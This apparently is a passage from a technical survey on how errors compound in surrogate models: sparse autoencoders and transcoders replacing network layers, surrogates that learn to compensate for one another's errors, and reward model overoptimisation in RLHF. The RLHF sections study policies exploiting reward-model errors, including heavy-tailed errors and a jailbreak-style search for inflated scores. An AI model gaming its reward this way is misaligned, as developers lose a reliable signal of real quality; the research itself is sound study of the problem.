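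On Gemma, teacher-forced replacement with ReSAEs raised cross-entropy by 0.026 to 0.058, depending on the spacing of the layers, while sequential replacement raised it by 0.743 to 1.093. Perplexity rose by 3–6% under teacher forcing but roughly doubled or tripled under sequential replacement. Nearly all the damage in sequential use therefore came from inputs altered by earlier replacements, and the teacher-forced test showed almost none of it. Ordinary SAEs did worse in sequential use, raising cross-entropy by 1.591 to 2.371, which multiplies perplexity by about 5 to 11.

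The Pythia results depended on how many features each SAE could use per token. The original model's cross-entropy was 2.260, and teacher-forced ReSAEs with 320 features reached 2.398. In sequential use, ReSAEs beat ordinary SAEs at 160 and 320 features, but ordinary SAEs did better with very few features. A ReSAE with too few features loses information that the linear prediction can't restore.

Ordinary SAEs on Pythia recovered 82–90% of the variance in the activations, and ReSAEs recovered 78–86%. A developer choosing by this reconstruction score would have picked the ordinary SAEs, which did more damage in most of the sequential tests.

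### Joint damage below the sum

Poduval and colleagues also measured whether the effects of several replacements add up. If $\Delta_S$ is the rise in cross-entropy after sequential replacement at a set of layers $S$, and $\Delta_{\{\ell\}}$ the rise after replacing layer $\ell$ alone, their overinteraction score is

$$\mathrm{OI}(S)=\Delta_S-\sum_{\ell\in S}\Delta_{\{\ell\}}.$$

Ordinary SAEs on Pythia had a strongly negative score, especially when they could use few features, meaning that their joint damage was less than the sum of their separate damages. One might expect the opposite if errors compound. ReSAEs with 80 or more features scored much closer to zero. Poduval and colleagues take this as a sign that ReSAEs combine more predictably, which is reasonable but doesn't explain the negative scores.

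Several mechanisms could produce them. SAEs at different layers may drop the same information, and losing it a second time does no further harm. A later SAE may also remove part of an earlier error, since it can output only combinations of its own features, which would help stabilise the loop. Or the damage may saturate, because once one replacement has ruined a prediction, another can't make it much worse. The experiments don't distinguish between these mechanisms.

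Altered inputs can cause large damage even when the overinteraction score is negative. The score compares sequential replacement with the sum of the single-layer damages, while the damage from altered inputs is measured against teacher-forced replacement. An ordinary SAE overwrites the whole residual stream, so a teacher-forced replacement at the last chosen layer removes every earlier error, and the teacher-forced result for all layers is the same as for the last layer alone. Suppose four layers have single-layer damages of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Their sum is 2.6, and the teacher-forced damage is 0.3. If sequential replacement causes damage of 1.8, the overinteraction score is $1.8 - 2.6 = -0.8$, but altered inputs have added $1.8 - 0.3 = 1.5$.

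Another reason the sum is a poor baseline for compounding is that when a researcher replaces only layer 0, the error already travels through all the remaining layers. $\Delta_{\{0\}}$ therefore includes any amplification by those layers, so the score can detect interactions between surrogates but not whether the network itself shrinks or enlarges an error.

### Full replacement in an image generator

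In image generation, replacement models have kept more of the original's behaviour than the 50% match might suggest. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) used FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into an image in four steps. The same network runs at each step, and each step's output is part of the next step's input, so errors can accumulate over both layers and steps.

They trained 32 transcoders, one for the image part and one for the text part of each of the first 16 blocks. The normalised error on clean inputs was between 0.04 and 0.30 for the image transcoders and at most 0.011 for the text ones. They then substituted all 32 at once, without error terms, and generated images for 512 prompts. The resulting latents, the compressed form that a decoder turns into pixels, had a mean cosine similarity of 0.784 to the original model's latents and a mean squared error of 0.479.

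In the examples Mazur and colleagues show, the layout, objects and style survived, while textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. They conclude that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. Errors didn't grow out of control over four steps, but 41 of the network's 57 blocks were still the originals and may have corrected some of the errors. An image can also keep its layout despite changes large enough to alter a language model's top token.

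The similarity of the images is weak evidence about mechanism, for the same reason as before. When Mazur and colleagues built local replacement models with stored errors, features carried 46% of the input to a typical image feature in the simplified graphs, and error nodes carried 30%. Some of that 30% came from cutting the graphs short rather than from the transcoders. For a typical text feature, other features carried 84% of the input.

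### Full replacement in vision transformers

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) varied the number of replaced layers in CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to text descriptions. CLIP's 12-layer image network processes one token for each patch of the image, plus a class token that gathers information from the patches. Only the class token's final vector determines the label.

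The transcoders were trained on activations from the unmodified network, but in the test each received the altered activations. For one version of CLIP, the original network's accuracy was 61.65% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories.

| Layers replaced | Cross-layer, class token only | Cross-layer, all tokens | Per-layer, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 61.39 | 61.20 | 61.48 |
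| 7–11 | 61.86 | 62.08 | 61.10 |
| 3–11 | 61.69 | 54.84 | 56.16 |
| 0–11 | 61.74 | 51.12 | 53.89 |

Replacing the last five layers at all tokens did not lower accuracy, but replacing the full set of layers lowered it by more than ten points. Poor reconstruction of the early layers doesn't explain the drop, because on clean inputs the transcoder recovered at least 96% of the variance at layer 0 but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9. Accuracy held when the layers with the worst reconstructions were replaced, and fell when earlier layers were replaced too and their errors had more layers to pass through.

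Two features of the test complicate that reading. Every longer run of replaced layers also includes earlier layers, so the number of surrogates and their position change together. Errors made in the patches in late layers also have few attention blocks left through which to reach the class token. In the last layer no such blocks remain, so replacing only the patches there leaves accuracy at exactly 61.65.

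Replacing the class token alone was safe at any depth. The patches still went through the original MLP blocks, so each attention block probably gave the class token nearly error-free information, much as a robot gets a new measurement at every step.

With every layer and token replaced, per-layer transcoders were slightly more accurate than cross-layer ones on all three datasets that Chatzoudis and colleagues tried. The ranking was the opposite in the 18-layer language model. Shorter paths between features evidently don't always lead to smaller errors at the output.

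Stable accuracy can also hide changes in behaviour. The supplement to *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* reports how often the predicted label changed on CIFAR-100. Replacing the class token in all layers left accuracy within 0.1 points of the original but changed 10.4% of the labels. Replacing the patches in the last five layers changed 15%, again with almost no effect on accuracy. In both cases the surrogates introduced about as many mistakes as they corrected. These changes matter little for a classifier but a lot for a model meant to explain the original. Replacing the patches in all 12 layers changed 35.2% of the labels and lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

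## Compensation: when a surrogate learns to correct errors instead of copying its target

Layer surrogates that researchers train separately on clean activations do much more damage when they run on one another's errors. One remedy is to train all of them together, inside the running network, until the final output matches the original's. Unlike DAgger, this method uses no correct answers from the original layers, only a comparison at the end of the network. The argument that this can backfire has four steps:

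1. A surrogate built to explain a network should compute what its target computes. Ameisen and colleagues study a replacement model as a proxy for the original, so any difference in mechanism becomes an error in the explanation.
2. A loss on the final output depends on all the surrogates jointly. Any combination that produces the right output scores well, whatever each layer contributes.
3. Sparse surrogates make systematic errors. A later surrogate that cancels an earlier one's errors can achieve a lower loss than one that copies its own layer.
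4. Training can therefore make the replacement model more accurate in closed-loop use while making its later surrogates less faithful to their layers.

Suppose the residual stream holds a single number, 10. Layer 1 adds 4, giving 14, and layer 2 adds half of its input, giving 21. Surrogate A replaces layer 1 but adds only 2, so surrogate B, which replaces layer 2, receives 12 instead of 14. B could respond in several ways:

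| What B does with the input 12 | B adds | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Copies layer 2 on the altered input | 6 | 18 |
| Ignores A's error and adds what layer 2 originally added | 7 | 19 |
| Cancels A's error | 9 | 21 |

Training on the final value favours cancellation, which B can do by adding three quarters of its input. If a researcher then puts only B into the original network, B adds 10.5 to 14 and outputs 24.5. Anyone who examined B to understand layer 2 would also wrongly conclude that the layer multiplies by 0.75 instead of 0.5.

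Training each surrogate on its own layer's true output leaves less room for compensation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this kind of training to sorting algorithms. Many different algorithms can sort a list, but two that have identical memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. Surrogates trained only on the final output don't have to match the intermediate steps.

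### End-to-end sparse autoencoders

Researchers had noticed this freedom before they trained transcoders this way. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a network's activations, including parts that hardly matter to the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) wanted the features to represent information that affects the network's predictions. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, they inserted an autoencoder into GPT-2 small, froze the network's weights and trained the autoencoder to preserve the network's output probabilities, with a penalty on feature activity.

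They recognised that the altered activations might reach the same output by a different route through the later layers. A third version of the autoencoder therefore had an additional penalty for moving those layers away from their original activations:

$$L=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y\,\|\,y)+\phi\,\|\mathbf z\|_1+\frac{\beta}{N-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{N-1}\big\|\hat{\mathbf a}^{(k)}-\mathbf a^{(k)}\big\|^2 .$$

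Here $y$ and $\hat y$ are the output distributions without and with the autoencoder, $\mathbf z$ is its vector of feature activations, $l$ is the layer where it sits and $N$ is the number of layers. The vectors $\mathbf a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{\mathbf a}^{(k)}$ are the original and altered activations at layer $k$, and $\phi$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalties.

They compared three autoencoders at layer 6 that did similar damage to the network's predictions:

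| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use | Added cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Final output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Final output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The output-trained autoencoder needed 60% fewer active features than the ordinary one, but it left the later layers' activations much further from the original model's. Training it again from a different random seed also produced quite different features, so many sets of features can evidently produce the same output. With the penalty on later activations, the features were similar across seeds, and the errors in the later layers were close to those of the ordinary autoencoder. Both new methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

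*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports the same instability for transcoders. It matches each feature to its closest counterpart in a transcoder trained from another seed, then averages the cosine similarities. For per-layer transcoders, the average was 0.81 after training on each layer's output and 0.44 after training on the network's final output. For cross-layer transcoders, it fell from 0.61 to 0.35.

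Braun and colleagues inserted only one autoencoder at a time, so it had no other surrogate's errors to correct. Their results show that training on the output can produce a different route through the network, but not that an autoencoder learns to compensate for errors. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes adapting the network to the autoencoder instead, so any correction happens inside the network that the autoencoder is supposed to explain.

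### Three ways to train, three ways to test

Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, who worked on the end-to-end autoencoders, are also among the authors of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which tests several surrogates together. The target is a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The researchers replaced all four MLP blocks with transcoders, which had on average 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer. They trained every transcoder in this comparison to match the original model's final output probabilities, but varied the inputs:

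- **Clean-input training.** Transcoders replace all four MLP blocks, but each receives the activations from an unmodified run of the original model.
- **Error-propagating training.** Transcoders replace all four blocks, and each receives activations that the earlier ones have altered.
- **Single-layer training.** One transcoder replaces one block while the rest of the network stays original.

They then evaluated each set in all three modes. An exact copy of every MLP block would do equally well in each. The original model's cross-entropy was 2.71, and the per-layer transcoders added the following amounts:

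| Training mode | Added loss in the same mode | Added loss in another mode |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with errors propagating |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 on clean inputs |
| Single-layer | 0.13–0.19, averaged over layers | 0.56–0.99 with all four together |

An added loss of 0.18 multiplies perplexity by 1.2, and an added loss of 2.9 to 3.5 multiplies it by 18 to 33. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that a transcoder trained on altered inputs learns both its MLP block's computation and the systematic errors of earlier transcoders, which they call a compensatory strategy.

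The result matters for attribution graphs because every transcoder in a local replacement model receives clean inputs, and transcoders trained with error propagation would do badly on those. The problem would not show in the final output, because the stored errors would compensate for it.

### How VPD avoids the mismatch

The same work introduces adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which splits the network's own weights instead of training new layers. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents, $W\approx\sum_c\mathbf u_c\mathbf v_c^\top$. Each subcomponent measures how much of the input lies along $\mathbf v_c$ and adds a proportional amount of $\mathbf u_c$ to the output. An extra term holds the part of $W$ that the sum misses.

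For every token, a separate network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c$, a number between 0 and 1. Training then scales the subcomponents by masks $m_c$:

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,\mathbf u_c\mathbf v_c^\top,\qquad g_c\le m_c\le1 .$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can be set anywhere from absent to full strength and the network's output should hardly change. The researchers train for this with random masks and with masks optimised to do as much damage as possible. A further penalty keeps the importances low. In the finished decomposition, about 205 of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use had nonzero importance for a typical token.

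VPD has to work under every combination of subcomponent removals, which penalizes hidden cancellation. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 in some direction and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only tested removing them together could label both unimportant. Removing just one shifts the result by 3, so VPD must label both important.

The same requirement excludes a decomposition that works as a lookup table. Such a decomposition could have a separate component for each training input, fitted to reproduce the network's output on that input without examining the network's internals. The outputs would match perfectly with every other component removed, but leaving some of the others in place would disrupt them.

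VPD raised the cross-entropy by 0.32 to 0.42 in all three evaluation modes. During training, the masks affect a random selection of the network's 24 weight matrices, sometimes one and sometimes all of them, so the subcomponents receive both clean and altered inputs. The masked network also keeps the original's architecture and nonlinear functions.

Transcoders did better than VPD in their own training mode. With 16 active features per layer, clean-input transcoders added 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. The researchers regard the difference as an expected consequence of VPD's faithfulness, but it could also mean that VPD fits the network less well.

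Even with stability in three modes, some combinations of unimportant subcomponents are unsafe to remove. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks and 40.2 after 320 steps. The researchers don't aim for complete robustness, because unused parts of a network produce small, random interference that a strong enough search can combine into a large effect. They leave open how much robustness a faithful decomposition needs.

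### Compensation or unfamiliar inputs?

The large losses show that jointly trained transcoders depend on their training conditions. Compensation would cause this dependence, but so could covariate shift. A transcoder trained on altered activations has never received clean ones, so it could fail on them even if it had copied its MLP block perfectly on altered inputs, without correcting any errors.

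Clean-input training makes this alternative harder to dismiss. The transcoders trained this way never received an error during training, so they couldn't learn to detect one in their input and undo it. Yet they had the largest losses in the other mode. They might still have compensated in another way, because all four transcoders contribute to the same final output. A later transcoder could learn which tokens an earlier one handles badly, recognise those tokens from its clean input and add a correction.

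Transcoders trained one layer at a time give a rough idea of how much unfamiliar inputs raise the loss without joint training. They had also never received altered activations, but running all four together added at most 0.99, not much more than the sum of their separate losses. Clean-input transcoders added about three times as much or more. Joint training on the output therefore seems to make surrogates depend on one another. But it also doesn't keep each layer's output close to the original, so it may push later inputs further from the transcoders' training inputs, and this covariate shift could account for much of the difference.

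VPD's stability can't settle the question either. Its training includes both kinds of input and penalises subcomponents that cancel each other, so it removes both possible causes at once.

A more direct test would be to restore the original MLP block at the last replaced layer and keep the earlier transcoders. If the loss rises, that layer's transcoder was improving the output in a way the original block doesn't. In the numerical example, restoring layer 2 after surrogate A lowers the final value from the correct 21 to 18. The last layer is the best place for this test because no later transcoder has adapted to the one being removed.

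Even then, the transcoder might only have been ignoring earlier errors, like a surrogate B that adds 7. Researchers could tell whether it was ignoring errors or compensating for them by comparing its output with the block's output on clean and on altered activations. If it were compensating, its output would go past the clean value in a direction that offsets the accumulated error, as when B adds 9.

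Covariate shift needs a separate control. Researchers could train transcoders on the same altered inputs, using the original block's output on those inputs as the target. This training is similar to DAgger and doesn't reward transcoders for correcting other surrogates' errors. If these transcoders fail equally badly on clean inputs, covariate shift is enough to explain the result.

Two other tools could help. One is to compare Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a small change in each input affects each output. This would show that surrogate B has a slope of 0.75 where layer 2 has 0.5, although a mismatch alone wouldn't reveal its cause. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) makes this comparison layer by layer for six transcoders on Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, so the method is practical well beyond toy networks.

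The other is a network whose true features are known. In one such testbed, *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a transcoder had a normalised error of only 0.01, but its output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 to the true ones. Researchers could repeat this with several jointly trained transcoders and measure whether their output directions move further from the true ones.

### Shallow circuits without errors to correct

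Cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent a network even when there are no errors to compensate for. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this on a small network that computes

$$(a\ \mathrm{XOR}\ b)\ \mathrm{AND}\ (c\ \mathrm{XOR}\ d),$$

where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but it computed them entirely from first-layer features. Its second-layer features never activated, so its circuit had one step where the network has two.

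The sparsity penalty causes this by favouring one cross-layer feature over a chain of separate ones. Compensation arises when a surrogate is trained on the joint output and other surrogates make errors, whereas this transcoder was trained on the true outputs of each layer and matched them all. The three-mode test would not detect the problem, because without reconstruction errors the clean and altered inputs are identical. Per-layer transcoders learned the correct two-step circuit in this toy network, although they also failed badly in the three-mode test.

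The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour, but nobody can say which is right unless the true circuit is known.

In an online discussion of the work, a reader suggested that faithfulness is about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, replied that two circuits can agree on those inputs too and still work differently. For example, one program might multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, and both would always give the same answer. The reader still cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions. The two positions are closer if those predictions include the effects of interventions. The toy transcoder gives the right answer for all 16 possible inputs, but its circuit wrongly implies that cutting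 the connection between the two layers would not change the answer.

Sparsity can distort a per-layer surrogate as well. Olah trained transcoders to copy a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate. When 5% of the training inputs were the same point, with ones in three coordinates, a transcoder developed a feature that activated on that point and produced its output directly. This required less feature activity than handling the coordinates separately, but the original layer doesn't treat that point specially. Penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's largely removed the feature. Olah doesn't recommend matching Jacobians exactly, because neurons that represent several features add small effects that a good explanation should leave out.

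### Surrogates that explain and surrogates that predict

Compensation is a defect in a surrogate built to explain its target, because the explanation then includes corrections that the target never makes. It may be useful in a surrogate built to predict an outcome. An engineer who replaces a language model's layers with ones that need less compute cares mainly about the final text, so a surrogate B that adds 9 is more useful than a faithful copy that adds 6. Likewise, if a world model has drawn a cup slightly out of place, a next frame that moves the cup back is better than one that continues accurately from the wrong position.

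The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about a network's features on six levels and distinguishes successful substitution from causal explanation. Claims near the top of the scale require changing a feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. A replacement model that compensates for errors can therefore be good evidence that substitution works but poor evidence about how the original model works.

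Even for prediction, compensation makes surrogates harder to maintain. When components correct one another's errors, improving one of them may make the whole system worse. In the numerical example, repairing surrogate A so that it adds the correct 4 would raise the final value from 21 to 24.5, because B would still correct for an error that A no longer makes.

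## Reward models: errors selected by the policy they train

A reward model's error affects its later inputs through the policy it trains. This is less direct than in a replacement model, where one surrogate's error goes straight into the next surrogate's input.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

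1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers. This gives the first policy, $\pi_1$.
2. For each prompt, sample two answers from $\pi_1$ and ask a person which is better.
3. Fit a reward model $\hat r$ to these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Starting from $\pi_1$, train a policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_1(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

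The second term penalises the policy for moving away from $\pi_1$, whose answers make up the reward model's training data. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some recent training recipes leave out the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler way to optimise against a reward model, and it changes no weights. It draws $n$ answers from $\pi_1$ and keeps the one with the highest score. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence from $\pi_1$ of about $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

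### Selection favours overrated answers

The exact solution to the objective in step 4 multiplies the probability of each answer under $\pi_1$ by $e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under $\pi_1$, but the reward model overrates one by 1 point and underrates the other by 1 point. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimised policy writes the overrated answer $e^4\approx55$ times as often as the other. Even if upward and downward errors are equally common in the reward model's training data, its errors on the answers it scores later are mostly upward.

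The simplest case is an error that has nothing to do with quality. Let an answer's true quality $X$ and the reward model's error $Z$ be independent standard normal variables, so that the score is $X+Z$. Best-of-$n$ sampling then gives these averages:

| Samples $n$ | KL divergence from $\pi_1$ | Score of the chosen answer | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
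| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Quality and error vary equally, so on average half of a high score is error. Someone who could choose by true quality would get 2.51 from the same 100 samples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normal variables. With both means at zero,

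$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=u]=u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)} .$$

The right side always rises with the score $u$, so a higher score still means a better answer on average, however strong the selection. The score does overstate the quality of the chosen answer, but in this example halving every score would give accurate expectations at every $n$. Overoptimisation in the stronger sense, where true quality falls while the score keeps rising, requires a different kind of error.

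### What makes true quality fall

One possibility is an error that grows away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to prefer longer answers because they were better in its data, although beyond some length they aren't. To put numbers on this, let the true quality of an answer of $x$ hundred words be $4x-x^2$, and let the first policy write answers of about 100 words. A reward model that can only represent a straight line learns a slope of about 2 there:

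| Length in words | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 5 | 4 |
| 300 | 7 | 3 |
| 400 | 9 | 0 |

Training on this score improves the answers until they reach 200 words and then makes them worse.

The error can also be heavy-tailed, meaning its probability falls more slowly than any exponential as its size increases. Suppose an answer with an error of 1,000 has a probability of one in a million under $\pi_1$. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like $\pi_1$ gains 10 points of average reward for a KL divergence of about 0.08. For comparison, picking the better of two samples gives a divergence of 0.19. The policy's true quality hardly changes, because 99% of its answers are the same. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that under heavy-tailed errors some policies reach arbitrarily high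 reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence, so a KL penalty doesn't prevent the problem. The proof doesn't establish whether training finds these policies. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for random token sequences and for a language model's own text looked mostly light-tailed. They also used a search method from jailbreak research to find token sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't exclude rare extreme errors.

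If the errors are light-tailed, then the falls in quality that other researchers have measured must come from a dependence between error and quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest this explanation and describe a case where the dependence is enough by itself. True quality is standard normal. The reward model is exact for answers with a quality above 1 or below −1, and for the rest it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Its average error is therefore zero at every level of quality. Keeping only answers that score above 1 gives an average quality of 0.74, but keeping only those above 4 gives 0.32, because most scores that high belong to mediocre answers with a lucky error. (At still stricter thresholds, the average creeps up towards 1. Kwa and colleagues state a limit of 0, which is a slip, but their point that quality stays bounded holds.)

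### Measuring the fall with a gold reward model

Measuring how a policy's true quality changes with optimisation requires many human judgements at each stage. To avoid that expense, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

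As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and $c_1$, $c_2$ for constants fitted to each proxy, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(c_1-c_2\,d)\quad\text{for best-of-}n,\qquad R(d)=d\,(c_1-c_2\log d)\quad\text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=c_1/(2c_2)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with 60,000. The independent-error example corresponds roughly to $c_2=0$, which gives a straight line that never turns down. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the downward term mainly to reward model errors outside the training distribution.

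Larger proxies had a smaller $c_2$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The policy settled at a smaller KL divergence, but its gold score at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

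A gold model makes the experiment cheap because its scores are defined as the truth, but this leaves out any mistakes people make when they compare answers. The gold and proxy models may also share errors because they have similar architectures and training, and the experiment treats those shared errors as correct scores.

GPT-3 policies are now of mainly historical interest, but later work has kept the design. In the newest version, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They asked how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons $M$. In their theory, the qualities of different answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and two limits apply to the gain over $\pi_1$. A policy within a KL divergence of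 $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. And $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers, so the gain can't exceed what the best of those would bring, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ if all of them are relevant to the prompt. The achievable gain therefore grows like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}} .$$

By this formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data-imposed ceiling by only 37%. A developer should let the KL divergence grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because the data can't support gains beyond that.

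A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the measured peaks well, with $R^2$ between 0.97 and 0.99 for noiseless labels. A curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but curves in $M$ and $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues optimised by choosing among up to 8,192 samples or by reweighting them, and did not train a policy. Their theory describes the height of the peak but not the fall after it. It assumes that the proxy scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, like the halved scores in the selection example. Optimising harder against such a proxy brings no further gain but does no harm.

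### Refitting without new labels

Ackermann and colleagues treat overoptimisation as covariate shift combined with misspecification. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward model parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs of answers from $\pi_1$, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest expected loss on pairs from a later policy $\pi_i$. As the number of training pairs from $\pi_1$ grows, the estimate converges to $\theta^\circ$. If no parameters reproduce human judgement exactly, $\theta^\circ$ and $\theta^*$ generally differ, so the estimate is wrong for the later policy even with unlimited data. Statisticians call such an estimator inconsistent. In the length example, training on more answers of about 100 words gives a more precise estimate of the slope of 2, but the best straight line for a policy that writes about 300 words has a slope of −2.

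Importance weighting corrects for this without any new labels. It multiplies the loss on each recorded pair by

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_i(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid x)},$$

so pairs that the later policy would write more often count for more. The human judgement cancels out of the ratio, because a person's preference between two given answers doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. If the recordings contain a few answers of about 300 words, the weights make these dominate, and the refitted slope turns negative.

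A few heavily weighted pairs then determine the whole fit. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove is proportional to the largest weight $W$. The part due to random sampling shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so if $W=100$, matching the unweighted bound on that part requires 10,000 times as many pairs. Weights for language are often far larger than 100. If the later policy makes each token of a 100-token answer only 5% more likely, the ratio for that answer is 131, and for two such answers it is about 17,000.

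In their language experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore compressed the weights almost completely by capping each ratio at 10 and then raising it to the power 0.001. No pair can then have a weight above about 1.002. Pairs that the later policy would almost never write count somewhat less. For example, a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely gets a weight of about 0.90.

They refitted the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. At each refit they also moved the reference point of the KL penalty from $\pi_1$ to the current policy, on the grounds that the new reward model is most accurate there. The table gives the share of answers that an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred to reference answers:

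| Policy and task | Standard RLHF | Two refits |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs. The refits added about a fifth to the training time of the smallest policy.

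It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the weights. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, standard training reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. Weakening the original KL penalty did not have the same effect. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two, and further refits raised it to 74.4% and then 74.9%. The new reference point therefore accounts for about two thirds of the improvement seen after two refits, and the 1.1-point difference between moving the reference point alone and using the full method with one refit is smaller than the variation between runs.

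A small demonstration with uncompressed weights is better evidence for the weighting itself. Its actions were points in a plane, the true reward had many peaks, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. Standard training stalled, while three rounds of weighted refitting came close to the best possible policy. But in two dimensions the first policy's samples cover the region that later policies reach, which samples of text can't do once the policy has moved far from the first one.

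### New labels in every round

The alternative is to keep asking the judges. In iterated RLHF, developers repeat the labelling, refitting and policy training with answers from the latest policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. Each round added preference labels for 1,000 instructions. They ran most settings with eight random seeds and varied three design choices:

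- **Data.** Train the reward model on the latest round's labels, on all rounds' labels, or on a mixed sample of the same size as one round.
- **Reward function.** Use the newest reward model, combine the scores of all the models so far, or average their weights.
- **Starting policy.** Begin each round from $\pi_1$, from the last trained policy, or from a point between the last round's starting and final weights.

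Pooling the labels from all rounds, as DAgger does, and restarting from $\pi_1$ worked best. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point with every method of combining the data. Pooling had its largest advantage at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

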